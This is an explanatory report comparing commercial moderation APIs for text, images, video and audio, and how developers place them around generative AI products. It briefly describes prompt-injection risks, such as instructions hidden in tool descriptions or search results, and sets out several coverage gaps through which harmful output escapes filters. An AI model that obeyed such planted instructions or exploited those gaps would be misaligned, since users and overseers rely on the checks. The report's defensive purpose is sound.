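# Commercial moderation APIs for text, images, video and audio, and how reliable they are as safety layers for generative AI

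## What a moderation API does with a piece of content

A moderation API is an online service that receives content from a developer's program and returns labels or scores for categories of harm, such as violence, hate or self-harm. (An API, or application programming interface, is the fixed form in which one program sends requests to another.) The content can be a chat message, a photograph, a video or a recording. Depending on the service, a higher score means either more confidence that the harm is present or more severe harm. Social platforms use these services to screen posts. Developers of generative AI products use them to check what the user sends before the model generates anything (an input check) and to check what the model has generated (an output check).

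Moderation APIs are older than today's chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free API that scored short texts for "toxicity", meaning roughly rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Developers of language models then began using the scores too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, counted 29 research papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it for such purposes (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). In August 2022 OpenAI opened a service designed from the start for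 generated text. It was free for content generated through OpenAI's own API and did not support other traffic at the time (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind as one reason.

### Neighbouring safeguards

Several other safeguards overlap with moderation APIs, and one product may use them all. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal is normally text generated by the model itself, which its maker trained to decline such requests. Makers also put their own filters around models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that, during its tests, one such filter stopped some prompts from reaching the model, and the API returned a code for prohibited content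 instead of an answer. Trained refusals and makers' filters come with a model and protect that model, whereas a developer can send a moderation API content from any source and get scores back. The distinction is slightly blurred at OpenAI, which makes models and also offers a free moderation API, but it matters in practice because the developer has to add the API and act on what it returns.

A developer can also run a classifier (a model that sorts content into classes) without an outside service. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight classifiers, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines. Like a moderation API, they take in content and return a verdict. But they also accept a written policy along with the content, so the developer decides what counts as harmful, whereas a hosted service usually has a fixed list of categories. A downloaded model also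 stays the same until the developer replaces it, while a vendor can change a hosted model at any time.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers re-scored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues see the same risk in OpenAI's service, because developers call it by the name omni-moderation-latest, and the model behind that name may change. This criticism applies more to the name than to the whole service, since OpenAI also publishes test figures for a dated version. But OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules built on its scores as it upgrades the model.

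Human moderators can weigh context that a score leaves out, but they are slow and expensive. Vendors present their services as a way to reduce moderators' work, and in many products a flag only adds the item to a human review queue.

OpenAI has also added a more general service, described in *Decisions*, that scores text and images against a rubric. It could do some of the same work, but it has no standing list of harms and is not a moderation API in the sense used here.

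### One request, from image to decision

OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, uses a single frame from a war film as its worked example. The developer's program sends the image, either as a web address or encoded in the request, and names the moderation model. The service returns an overall flag, here "true", and three entries for each of thirteen categories: a score between 0 and 1, a yes/no flag, and the types of input the score applies to.

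| Category | Score | Flag | Input examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.86 | yes | image |
| Graphic violence | 0.38 | no | image |
| Self-harm | 0.001 | no | image |
| Harassment | 0.001 | no | none |

The last two rows look alike and mean different things. For self-harm, the classifier examined the picture and found next to nothing. Harassment is a category that OpenAI scores only in text, so its small number carries no information about the picture at all. (According to the guide, such categories return a score of exactly 0 for an image sent alone. The guide's own example has small non-zero numbers instead, so the list of input types is the safer field to check.)

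The 0.86 is a measure of confidence, not of how violent the frame is. OpenAI has calibrated its scores since 2024 to track probability, so if the calibration holds, about 86 of every 100 items with this score fall under the company's definition of violence. That definition covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which includes a war film. The flag is therefore correct, but blocking the image because of it would still be a mistake on a film-discussion app.

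Nothing happens to the image until the developer's program acts. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer, or intervening with accounts that submit flagged material, and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a simple policy, used by software that wraps the service for text. The wrapper rejects a text if OpenAI has flagged it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the developer changes it. A text with the same scores as the war-film frame would meet both conditions. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would not let it through, because OpenAI's flag is enough to reject it, so the threshold can make the wrapper stricter than OpenAI's flags but not more lenient.

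Since June 2026, developers have been able to request scores for the user's input and the model's answer in the same call that generates the answer, according to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026). These scores don't block anything either. The model "still generates normally", according to the guide, and a program that ignores the scores will show the user whatever the model produced. Flags on the answer also need some interpretation, because a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can trigger one.

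### Counting the errors

A check of this kind can miss harmful content, which is under-moderation, or flag legitimate content, which is over-moderation. Three figures describe how often it does each. Suppose that a check examines 100 items, of which 10 are truly harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
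| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the check flags, which in this example is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, which is 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags, which is 9 of 90, or 10%.

All of these figures come from the same 100 items, and a vendor could pick whichever sounds best. More than half the flags in a moderator's queue are wrong, even though a 10% false-positive rate may seem tolerable. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because this check gets 89 items right and a check that never flagged anything would get 90.

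Developers often have to choose a service without knowing how much harmful content it misses or how often it flags harmless content. *SITO* (2026), a test that the company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned of one commercial safety API, reports that independent evidence on these errors is scarce, and scarcer outside English. In its documentation, which described a different version of the model from the one tested, the API's vendor acknowledged that it had not measured the false-positive rate on harmless text.

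### How OpenAI made its 2022 classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI built the text-only classifier behind its original moderation endpoint. That model is no longer current, but the method explains a good deal about where moderation services work well and where they don't.

The team began by defining five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided the first three by severity. Under hate, a call for violence against a group ranks as more severe than a derogatory stereotype. The definitions also describe content that annotators should not flag, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. The finished model gave eight scores, one for each broad category plus one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening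 hate and extremely graphic violence.

People then labelled examples according to these definitions, and much of the effort went into keeping the labels consistent. The researchers held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They also audited the annotators, but plain accuracy was a poor measure because harmful examples were so rare that an annotator could agree with the auditor almost all the time while getting most of the harmful ones wrong. The auditors instead measured errors on 20 samples per category, 10 that annotators had marked as harmful and 10 that the model rated above 50%. To find wrong labels already in the training data, the team split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. They flagged examples where the model disagreed with the label, and auditors checked some of them. If more than 30%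 of those checked had wrong labels, annotators reviewed all the flagged examples again.

Harmful content was also so rare in live traffic that labeling random samples was inefficient. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. They labeled some random samples to keep the data close to ordinary traffic, some with high scores, which were probably harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 samples each, roughly 40% of the samples chosen this way contained some kind of harm, compared with 3.4% of random samples.

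For categories where even this found too few examples, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 write more. They also used synthetic text to counter a bias in earlier versions of the classifier, which had rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, presumably because identity terms appear so often in hateful training text. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or something like "black blanket", which makes it harmless. Training on such pairs pushes the classifier to flag the combination of a group and an insult rather than either alone.

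OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) repeats the measured gain from this step, which it says came from an earlier version of the model. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is in effect the average precision over all levels of recall, so on average about 55% of flags for hate were right, up from about 42%. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate, the share of checked items that are truly harmful. For hate in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, that rate was 0.0017.

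Labelled samples of live traffic improved the classifier more than the synthetic examples did. When the team added 60,000 of these samples, the figure for hate rose to 0.843. The difference was greater for self-harm, where the figure was 0.063 with public data alone, 0.086 with synthetic examples and 0.621 with live traffic. For extremely graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the basic model worse. Markov and colleagues attribute the weak initial results to distribution shift, a difference between the content a classifier was trained on and the content it is given in use. Public datasets consist largely of short posts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while prompts to a language model are often much longer.

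Results also depend on how the categories are defined. In a comparison with Perspective, OpenAI's classifier did better on test data labelled with OpenAI's categories, and Perspective did better on most of the labels in Jigsaw's own dataset. A developer whose users write differently from OpenAI's, or who defines harassment differently, should expect worse results than the published figures. The researchers also acknowledged that only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and that the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate.

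On 26 September 2024, OpenAI replaced these text-only classifiers with omni-moderation, a model built on GPT-4o that accepts both text and images. It added two categories, for advice on violent and non-violent wrongdoing, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reported better results in 98% of the 40 languages tested. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 27 October 2025 as the date the old models stopped working. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide still lists omni-moderation as the current general model. OpenAI says it trained the model using real traffic, active learning, expert labels and some synthetic text, the same ingredients it described in 2022.

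The gains on English text look uneven. OpenAI's developer sheet reports an AUPRC of 0.875 for violence and 0.832 for harassment, up from 0.737 and 0.619 in the 2022 paper, but the figure for hate barely changed, from 0.797 to 0.790. Both documents refer to the same public test set, but the newer one also covers categories that did not exist in 2022. OpenAI must therefore have changed or extended the data, so the comparison is only rough.

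## Which services cover text, images, video and audio

OpenAI's current moderation model accepts text and images but not audio or video, according to its reference page, *omni-moderation*. A developer whose product generates speech or video therefore needs another service, or must convert the content into a form the model accepts, such as a transcript or still frames. Most alternatives come from cloud companies that also sell storage and computing, and a few come from specialist firms.

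### What the main providers offer

Microsoft's service is Azure AI Content Safety, which the price list now calls Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. It has one API for text, one for images and a third, still in preview, for images combined with text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the limits per request as 10,000 characters of text or a 4 MB image. The service rates content in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes the rating as the severity of the consequences of showing the content. Text ratings run from 0 to 7, while the image API returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6. OpenAI's scores measure confidence instead, so a mild case can score as high as an extreme one, and a developer can't reuse an OpenAI threshold with Microsoft's service.

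Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), splits the work among three products. The oldest is Rekognition, which labels what is visible in images and stored videos. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* lists limits of six hours and 10 GB per video. Rekognition's moderation labels include sexual content, violence, weapons, drugs, alcohol, tobacco, gambling, hate symbols and rude gestures, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The labels form a hierarchy, so a developer can block a whole branch or only part of it. AWS (2024) added 26 labels and a third level to the hierarchy. The service also began to identify animated and illustrated content, so developers can set different rules for cartoons and photographs.

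Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails checks the prompts and responses of generative AI models, as text or images, in six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards or its developer's instructions). Developers can use it with the models AWS hosts or call it without them. Unlike OpenAI's service, it can block content itself. Its settings are easy to misread because filter strength and the service's confidence that content is harmful are both rated low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a "Low" filter blocks only content classed as harmful with high confidence, while a "High" filter also blocks content classed as harmful with medium or low confidence.

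Amazon's third product is a feature of its transcription service, Amazon Transcribe. It uses tone and pitch as well as words to detect toxic speech, which it sorts into seven categories, including threats, insults and sexual harassment, according to AWS's *Amazon Transcribe supports Toxicity Detection for spoken conversations* (2023). In a walkthrough of the feature, AWS limited it to US English and to batch processing, in which the developer uploads recordings and collects the results later, so it doesn't suit a voice assistant that has to answer immediately. AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* describes the feature as a tool for conversations between people in online games and social chat. Good results on that speech may not carry over to a chatbot's synthetic speech.

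Google divides its tools in a similar way. SafeSearch, part of its Cloud Vision service, rates images for adult, racy, violent, medical and spoof content on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely. Google's Natural Language service includes text moderation, and its Model Armor screens the prompts and responses of language models. The French AI company Mistral launched a text moderation API in November 2024. Besides the usual harms, its categories included tailored medical, legal and financial advice, which a bank or pharmacy may not want its chatbot to give. Among the specialists, Hive and Sightengine offer moderation for text, images and video, and Modulate's ToxMod analyses voice chat in games.

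The table compares the services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Perspective, Jigsaw's free text scorer.

| Service | Media | Categories | Result | Price | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Text, images | 13, of which 7 apply to text only | Score from 0 to 1 and a yes/no flag for each | Free | Images up to 20 MB; rate limits depend on account tier |
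| Azure AI Content Safety | Text, images, image with text (preview) | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Severity from 0 to 7; for images 0, 2, 4 or 6 | $0.38 per 1,000 text records, $0.75 per 1,000 images, after a free allowance | Azure account in a supported region |
| Amazon Rekognition | Images, stored video | Sexual, violent and disturbing content, weapons, drugs, hate symbols and others | Labels with confidence from 0 to 100 | By number of images or length of video | AWS account; JPEG and PNG images |
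| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Text, images | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack | Confidence from none to high; can block | By use | AWS account; image coverage varies by region |
| Amazon Transcribe toxicity detection | Recorded speech | Sexual harassment, hate speech, threat, abuse, profanity, insult, graphic | Confidence score for each | By use | AWS account; US English |
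| Perspective | Text | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack, profanity | Score for each | Free | Closed to new users |

The Azure prices come from *AI Content Safety*, Turbo360's third-party guide to Azure's charges. They are about half the launch prices listed in Microsoft's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023), which were $0.75 per 1,000 text records and $1.50 per 1,000 images. A text record holds up to 1,000 characters, so long answers cost more to check than short ones. For example, if a chatbot has a million exchanges a month, each with a 500-character question (one record) and a 1,500-character answer (two records), checking them all costs about $1,140 a month. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* lists a free allowance of 5,000 text records a month, which would cover only about 1,700 of those exchanges.

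OpenAI would charge nothing for the same traffic, but the rate limits on its two lowest account tiers are too low to handle it. A million exchanges a month is about 23 a minute. At roughly four characters per token (the unit in which language models process text), that is about 11,600 tokens a minute even if the traffic is spread evenly, and those tiers allow 10,000. OpenAI raises an account's tier as its owner uses the API more and spends more on it, so in practice the free service is most useful to OpenAI's paying customers.

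### Services that are closing

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ahead of the shutdown in December, and isn't offering direct help with migration. Replacing Perspective may take some work, because its categories don't closely match those of other services. According to the directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, it scores comments in 18 languages for the effect they might have on a conversation. A rude remark about a film can be toxic in this sense without falling under hate, violence or any other harm on OpenAI's list.

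Microsoft deprecated an older service, Azure Content Moderator, in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. It directs customers to Azure AI Content Safety instead. The old classifiers work only in English and give a yes or no for each type of content, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, while the new ones grade severity and handle other languages. Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* lists video among the media that the old service checks, but the new one has APIs only for text and images. Customers who moderate video will have to extract frames and submit them as images, or find another vendor.

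AWS closed two Amazon Rekognition features, Streaming Video and Bulk Image Analysis, to new customers on 30 April 2026. Accounts that had used them in the previous 12 months keep access. According to AWS's notice, *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, other Rekognition features are unaffected, so moderation of stored video should still be open to new customers. For live streams, AWS now suggests taking frames from the video and sending them to the image API.

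Developers who stay with a service can also guard against unannounced changes to its model. Rekognition includes its model version in every response, so developers can at least log when it changes. Developers who call OpenAI's dated snapshot by name instead of using "latest" should get consistent behavior.

### What a service accepts and what it examines

A list of accepted file types gives little information about which kinds of harm a service looks for in each medium and language. For example, OpenAI's model applies only six of its thirteen categories to images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three self-harm categories. The other seven work only on text: harassment, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, advice on illicit acts, such advice involving violence or weapons, and sexual content involving minors.

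For an image sent alone, a score of 0 in any of these seven categories means only that the classifier didn't check for that harm. For example, a user might have an image generator draw a recruitment poster for a neo-Nazi group, with a swastika on it. The poster contains no nudity, injury or self-harm, so OpenAI's service could return a 0 for hate and no flags at all. If a program stores only the overall flag, its record for the poster will look the same as its record for a harmless picture.

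Words inside a picture raise the same problem. The developer can extract them with text-recognition software and send them to OpenAI as text. This allows a slogan to be checked against the seven missing categories, but it doesn't help detect the swastika. Sending the user's prompt along with the picture helps only if the prompt is hateful. Another service would be a better choice for the symbol, since Rekognition has labels for hate symbols and Amazon's and Microsoft's definitions of hate cover images. For sexual images of minors, OpenAI has a separate classifier that only approved organisations can use, and it tells developers not to send suspected material to the general model.

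Bedrock Guardrails can apply all six of its categories to images, but only in four AWS regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight others, including Ireland, London and Sydney, the image filter is still a preview and does not cover misconduct or prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. The image filter is also off until the developer enables it, and the sample code on the same page enables the misconduct and prompt attack categories only for text. A developer who copied the sample would not be checking images for either category, so the filter would not screen a photographed page of lock-picking instructions for misconduct.

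Even where a category applies, the service may examine only part of the file. Bedrock's filter evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image, so it would not check a threat that appears later in a screenshot. For Rekognition, AWS recommends that the smallest object of interest measure at least 5% of the image's shorter side, which is 45 pixels in a 1600 by 900 picture. It also warns that the service may miss more inappropriate content in images smaller than 320 by 240 pixels.

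Some harmful messages appear only when text and image are read together. Microsoft's definitions include the example of an ordinary photograph of a person with Parkinson's disease, with a caption joking that he has just friended and unfriended someone 45 times in 15 seconds. Together they mock a disabled man, and Microsoft rates the combination as medium severity for hate. Separate checks would probably pass both the photograph and the caption, since each is harmless alone. Microsoft's API for an image with text is meant for such cases, though it is still in preview and accepts only 1,000 characters. An older description in Microsoft's *Transparency Note* limits it to hate, but the definitions now include severity scales for all four categories.

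Microsoft says Azure AI Content Safety supports more than 100 languages, but it trained and tested the models specifically on eight: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It warns that quality may vary in the others, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and asks customers to do their own testing.

### How definitions of the same harm differ

Suppose a news app sends each service a press photograph of a man bleeding from a head wound after a street attack, with no attacker or weapon visible. All the services have some form of violence category, but they define it differently, so their results differ.

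OpenAI's definition of violence covers any content that depicts physical injury and makes no exception for news, so the photograph falls under it, as the war film did. Microsoft grades images largely by gore, which would put the photograph at low, medium or high severity depending on how much blood it shows. Microsoft includes material in journalistic contexts in severity 0, but that exemption is written for text, and nothing in a photograph sent by itself shows that it comes from a newspaper, so the developer could not safely rely on the exemption.

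The photograph should pass under Bedrock's definition of violence. AWS defines it as glorifying or threatening physical harm, along with images of weapons where there is an intent to harm, and the photograph has none of these. But the filter may block more than the definition covers. A comment in AWS's sample code says the prompt "A gun" should be blocked as violence, even though it contains no threat or stated intent. Rekognition's labels describe what is visible rather than whether it is harmful. AWS (2019) included blood and wounds among these labels, so the photograph would probably get one, and the app's own rules would determine whether that matters.

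A developer comparing services on "violence" is therefore comparing different things. If one service flags more of a test set than another, it may have a better classifier or just a broader definition.

Vendors also define hate differently. OpenAI reserves the category for attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability or caste, and its guide classifies hateful content about chess players as harassment. Microsoft has no harassment category, and its hate category also covers personal appearance, body size and plain insults. It gives "you are an idiot" as an example of content correctly flagged as hate, at severity 2. Amazon would presumably classify the same remark as an insult. A mocking comment about someone's weight could count as harassment, hate or an insult, depending on the vendor.

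Microsoft's lower severity levels also contain material that few people would call harmful. On the text scale for hate, level 2 includes positive statements about identity groups and level 3 includes hostile stereotypes. The shorter scale merges these into a single level 2, so both kinds of statement can get the same score. The image API has only the shorter scale, and Microsoft's examples of low-severity images include the "No Hate Speech" movement. An app that blocked every image rated 2 or above could remove images from anti-racism campaigns.

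How a service handles self-harm can affect how a product treats people in distress. OpenAI has a separate category for users who say they are harming themselves or intend to, so an app can show those users a helpline while blocking instructions for self-harm. Microsoft rates all self-harm content on a single severity scale. Its example of level 3 is a bereaved person who mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice, one level below mockery of suicide victims. A developer who blocks level 3 and above would therefore block that person's message. Bedrock's six categories don't include self-harm.

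### Harms that few services list

The services cover fraud only partly. OpenAI's illicit category covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and Bedrock's misconduct category covers seeking or providing information about crime, including defrauding people. A request for tips on running a romance scam fits both. A finished scam message is harder to classify because it gives no advice and may read like any other affectionate note. None of Microsoft's four categories mentions fraud. Its *Transparency Note* lists screening for fake reviews and helping to prevent the spread of misinformation among the service's intended uses, but the default categories don't obviously support either use.

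OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not list defamation among their moderation categories. The omission is understandable, because whether a damaging claim is defamatory depends partly on whether it is true, which a classifier cannot determine from the sentence alone. But chatbots do invent accusations against real people, and these services are unlikely to flag a calmly worded false statement that a named doctor lost her licence.

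The listed categories also omit imitation of a real person. A sexual deepfake should trigger a sexual category because of the nudity, but a fake photograph of a politician accepting an envelope of cash would match none of the categories. Rekognition has separate features for recognising celebrities and comparing faces, which would help a developer find generated pictures of famous people. These features would not show whether a picture is a parody, an authorised advertisement or a deception, and most victims of impersonation aren't celebrities.

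Stereotypes appear mainly in Microsoft's definitions, at the lower levels of the hate category. One example is a photograph whose caption says everyone assumes the person got good maths grades because they are Asian. Such definitions can cover stereotypes that are stated explicitly, but image generators can also produce stereotypes by repetition, such as by drawing nearly every nurse as a woman. No single picture in the series is objectionable, so an API that checks one item at a time can't detect the pattern, whatever its categories.

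Developers can fill some gaps themselves. Azure has two preview features for custom categories. One trains a classifier on the customer's examples but works only in English, and the other matches text and images against emerging patterns that the customer defines. Customers can also train Amazon's Custom Labels to detect new kinds of unsafe images. AWS suggests starting with tens of images per label and adding more where the results are poor. With all of these features, the customer takes on work the vendor would otherwise do, including finding examples and measuring errors.

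### What providers disclose about accuracy

OpenAI discloses more than Microsoft or Amazon, publishing figures for each category on a named version of its model. Microsoft declines to give a general accuracy figure because, it says, accuracy depends on the customer's use and data. That is fair, since definitions and content vary so much, but a vendor can still publish results on a described test set. The *Transparency Note* warns that the service may miss harmful content in unclear or edited images, and that its text results are more accurate for shorter inputs, which is a drawback for chatbots that write long answers.

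Amazon's most prominent number is for Bedrock's image filters, which *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) says block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. This is a best case, and a developer can't tell from the number alone which harms it covers or how many harmless images the filters block. The second omission matters because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. For Rekognition, AWS reported the error rates of its 2019 model as improvements on the previous one. Without the earlier rates, a reader can't tell whether errors fell from, say, 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

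Both companies tell customers to run their own tests. AWS also gives this advice for speech toxicity detection, and Microsoft suggests starting with about 50 texts or images per category. Fifty is enough to expose a serious problem but too few to choose between two decent services. If a service caught 45 of 50 harmful images, its measured recall would be 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

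## How developers build moderation into a generative application

A developer can run a moderation check at several points between a user's message and the answer on the screen, and the classifier has different information at each. Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot that helps tenants write letters. A tenant uploads a PDF of a letter from his landlord and types, "Answer this so he never bothers me again, then email it to him." The chatbot's model can read files and call tools, which are functions in the developer's program that do things such as look up a law or send an email.

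An input check on the typed message can save money, because the developer doesn't pay for an answer to a blocked message. It works well when the request is plainly harmful, but the tenant's request is ambiguous. He may want a firm letter or a threatening one, and no classifier can predict from his sentence what the model will write.

The uploaded letter needs its own check. It may contain threats from the landlord, which would be a poor reason for the application to refuse to help the tenant, or a harmful request that the typed message leaves out. OpenAI's moderation model accepts only text and images, so the developer has to extract the text from the PDF first. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Model Armor doesn't screen documents when it is connected to models on that platform, so developers have to send documents to Model Armor directly.

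Next, the model calls the email tool with the landlord's address and the text of the letter as arguments. If the model has written a threat, it may appear only in the arguments, while the answer on the screen says "I've sent your reply." Checking the arguments is the last chance to stop the letter. A tool's output may need checking too. An email tool returns only a confirmation, but a web search returns text written by strangers, which may contain abuse or instructions aimed at the model.

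An output check can catch harm that the request gave no sign of, but it can't establish whether the answer is true or what the reader will do with it. In this example, the email has already been sent by the time the check runs.

Developers can review the logs later to find patterns across messages. If a tenant sends his landlord forty letters in a week, each may be polite enough to pass every check, and only their number makes them harassment. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer advises logging each moderation result with the user and a request ID, and storing the message itself only if there is a legal reason. That is better for privacy, but a reviewer who has only the scores can't tell whether a message made a threat or quoted one.

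### A separate call or scores with the answer

OpenAI's customers can run these checks as separate calls to the moderation endpoint, or request scores in the same call that generates the answer. A separate call adds a delay, but it can come first, so that a flagged message never reaches the model. The combined call returns scores only after the model has written its answer. A reply in the forum thread, apparently from OpenAI, recommends the separate endpoint for screening input before generation.

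The combined call is convenient when one model's output becomes the input for the next step, because the program gets moderation scores at each step without extra requests. According to OpenAI, it also covers tool-call arguments and tool outputs that appear in the conversation, so it would score the tenant's letter. The charity's program would have to check that score before sending the email.

Tool names, tool descriptions and schemas (the formal lists of fields that a tool or a response must contain) are not covered. The developer usually writes these, so they are unlikely to contain anything harmful. But some applications load tools from outside suppliers, and a hostile supplier could hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. Sending the description to OpenAI's separate endpoint might not help much, since none of its thirteen categories covers such attacks.

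Developers can reduce the delay by running an input check at the same time as the model. Writer, which sells a platform for building AI agents, offers this option and holds the answer until both have finished. The user waits only for the slower of the two, though the developer may pay for an answer that is never shown because the input failed the check.

### Filters attached to hosted models

Microsoft and Amazon also attach filters to the models they host, which can block content without any action by the developer's program. Azure's filters are on by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that run on both the prompt and the answer. The program gets an error if they reject the prompt, and usually a code showing that the filter intervened, with no text, if they reject the answer.

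Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Low-severity content passes, which should include messages like the bereaved person's request for advice. The defaults also check prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and answers for known text, such as song lyrics, and known code. For image generators, Microsoft also checks prompts for public figures and for requests for deceptive pictures of political candidates. Neither is among the four categories of its standalone service. The defaults don't apply to Whisper, a speech-recognition model.

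Customers can change the threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. The approval requirement can cause trouble for legitimate users. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions, which clinicians have to document.

Azure lets developers give separate settings to an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools. These settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If they check only input and output for violence, the agent's tool calls aren't scanned for it, however strict the model's settings are. Checks on tool calls are still a preview feature and work only for agents built with Microsoft's own agent service. The charity would need to use that service and turn on the feature for Azure to check the tenant's letter before it went out.

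The severity settings are also easy to get wrong. Microsoft's documentation describes the setting that flags content of low severity or higher as the "least restrictive", although it flags the most. Developers should therefore test their settings in the finished application. Klymok (2025) reported on the support forum that a custom filter worked in Azure's test window but not when an agent called the same model.

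Amazon Bedrock's guardrails normally apply only when a request refers to one, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains. A developer can therefore leave them out by mistake. Companies that build on Bedrock may also pass the choice on to their customers. For example, Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* tells users of the company's business software to set a field to "true" to enable the guardrails. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to enforce a guardrail on all model calls in an account or organisation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* warns that the safeguards won't run if the identifier is wrong, but the models won't run either, so somebody should notice the mistake.

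Even an active guardrail doesn't check everything. When a developer attaches one to Bedrock's Converse API, an interface for chat applications, the guardrail skips tool definitions, tool results and the arguments that the model generates for a tool call, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. The tenant's letter would therefore go out unchecked even if the charity had turned on every filter. To prevent this, the charity's program could send the letter to Guardrails in a separate call. Guardrails also doesn't check the model's reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so an app that displays the reasoning would show users unchecked text.

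Google relies more on the model's own behaviour. In the Gemini API, the adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety settings* says that the model is safe enough for most uses without them, and that protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. A developer who moves a product from Azure to the Gemini API could lose a layer of filtering without noticing.

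### Streamed answers

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing text while the model is still producing it, which makes the output harder to check. OpenAI's combined call returns scores only when the full output exists, so a developer who uses it must either hold back the whole answer or show it and be ready to remove it. Alternatively, the developer can collect the text in pieces and send each piece to the moderation endpoint.

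Azure's default filter holds back each chunk of text, checks it and then releases it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Customers can choose an asynchronous filter, which lets text appear immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees that this filter will flag offending content within about 1,000 characters. That is roughly 170 words, enough for a short set of dangerous instructions. The app then has to remove text that the user may already have read. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal tools and creative writing.

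Bedrock offers the same choice, also with the safer mode as the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that the asynchronous mode can't mask personal information. For Bedrock's agents, the default is a check every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), so a 1,500-character answer takes about 30 checks. A longer interval needs fewer checks but makes the text appear in larger chunks. Text is still easier to handle than live video, because a short pause in a written answer does little harm.

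Some developers change the setting because the pauses annoy them. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, lists switching to the asynchronous filter among the solutions users have reported. Switching can make a chatbot feel faster, but it also exposes the chatbot's users to unchecked text.

The table compares the options from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

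| Option | On by default | Effect of a flag | Streamed text | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, separate call | No | None until the program acts | The program must send pieces itself | Whatever the program sends |
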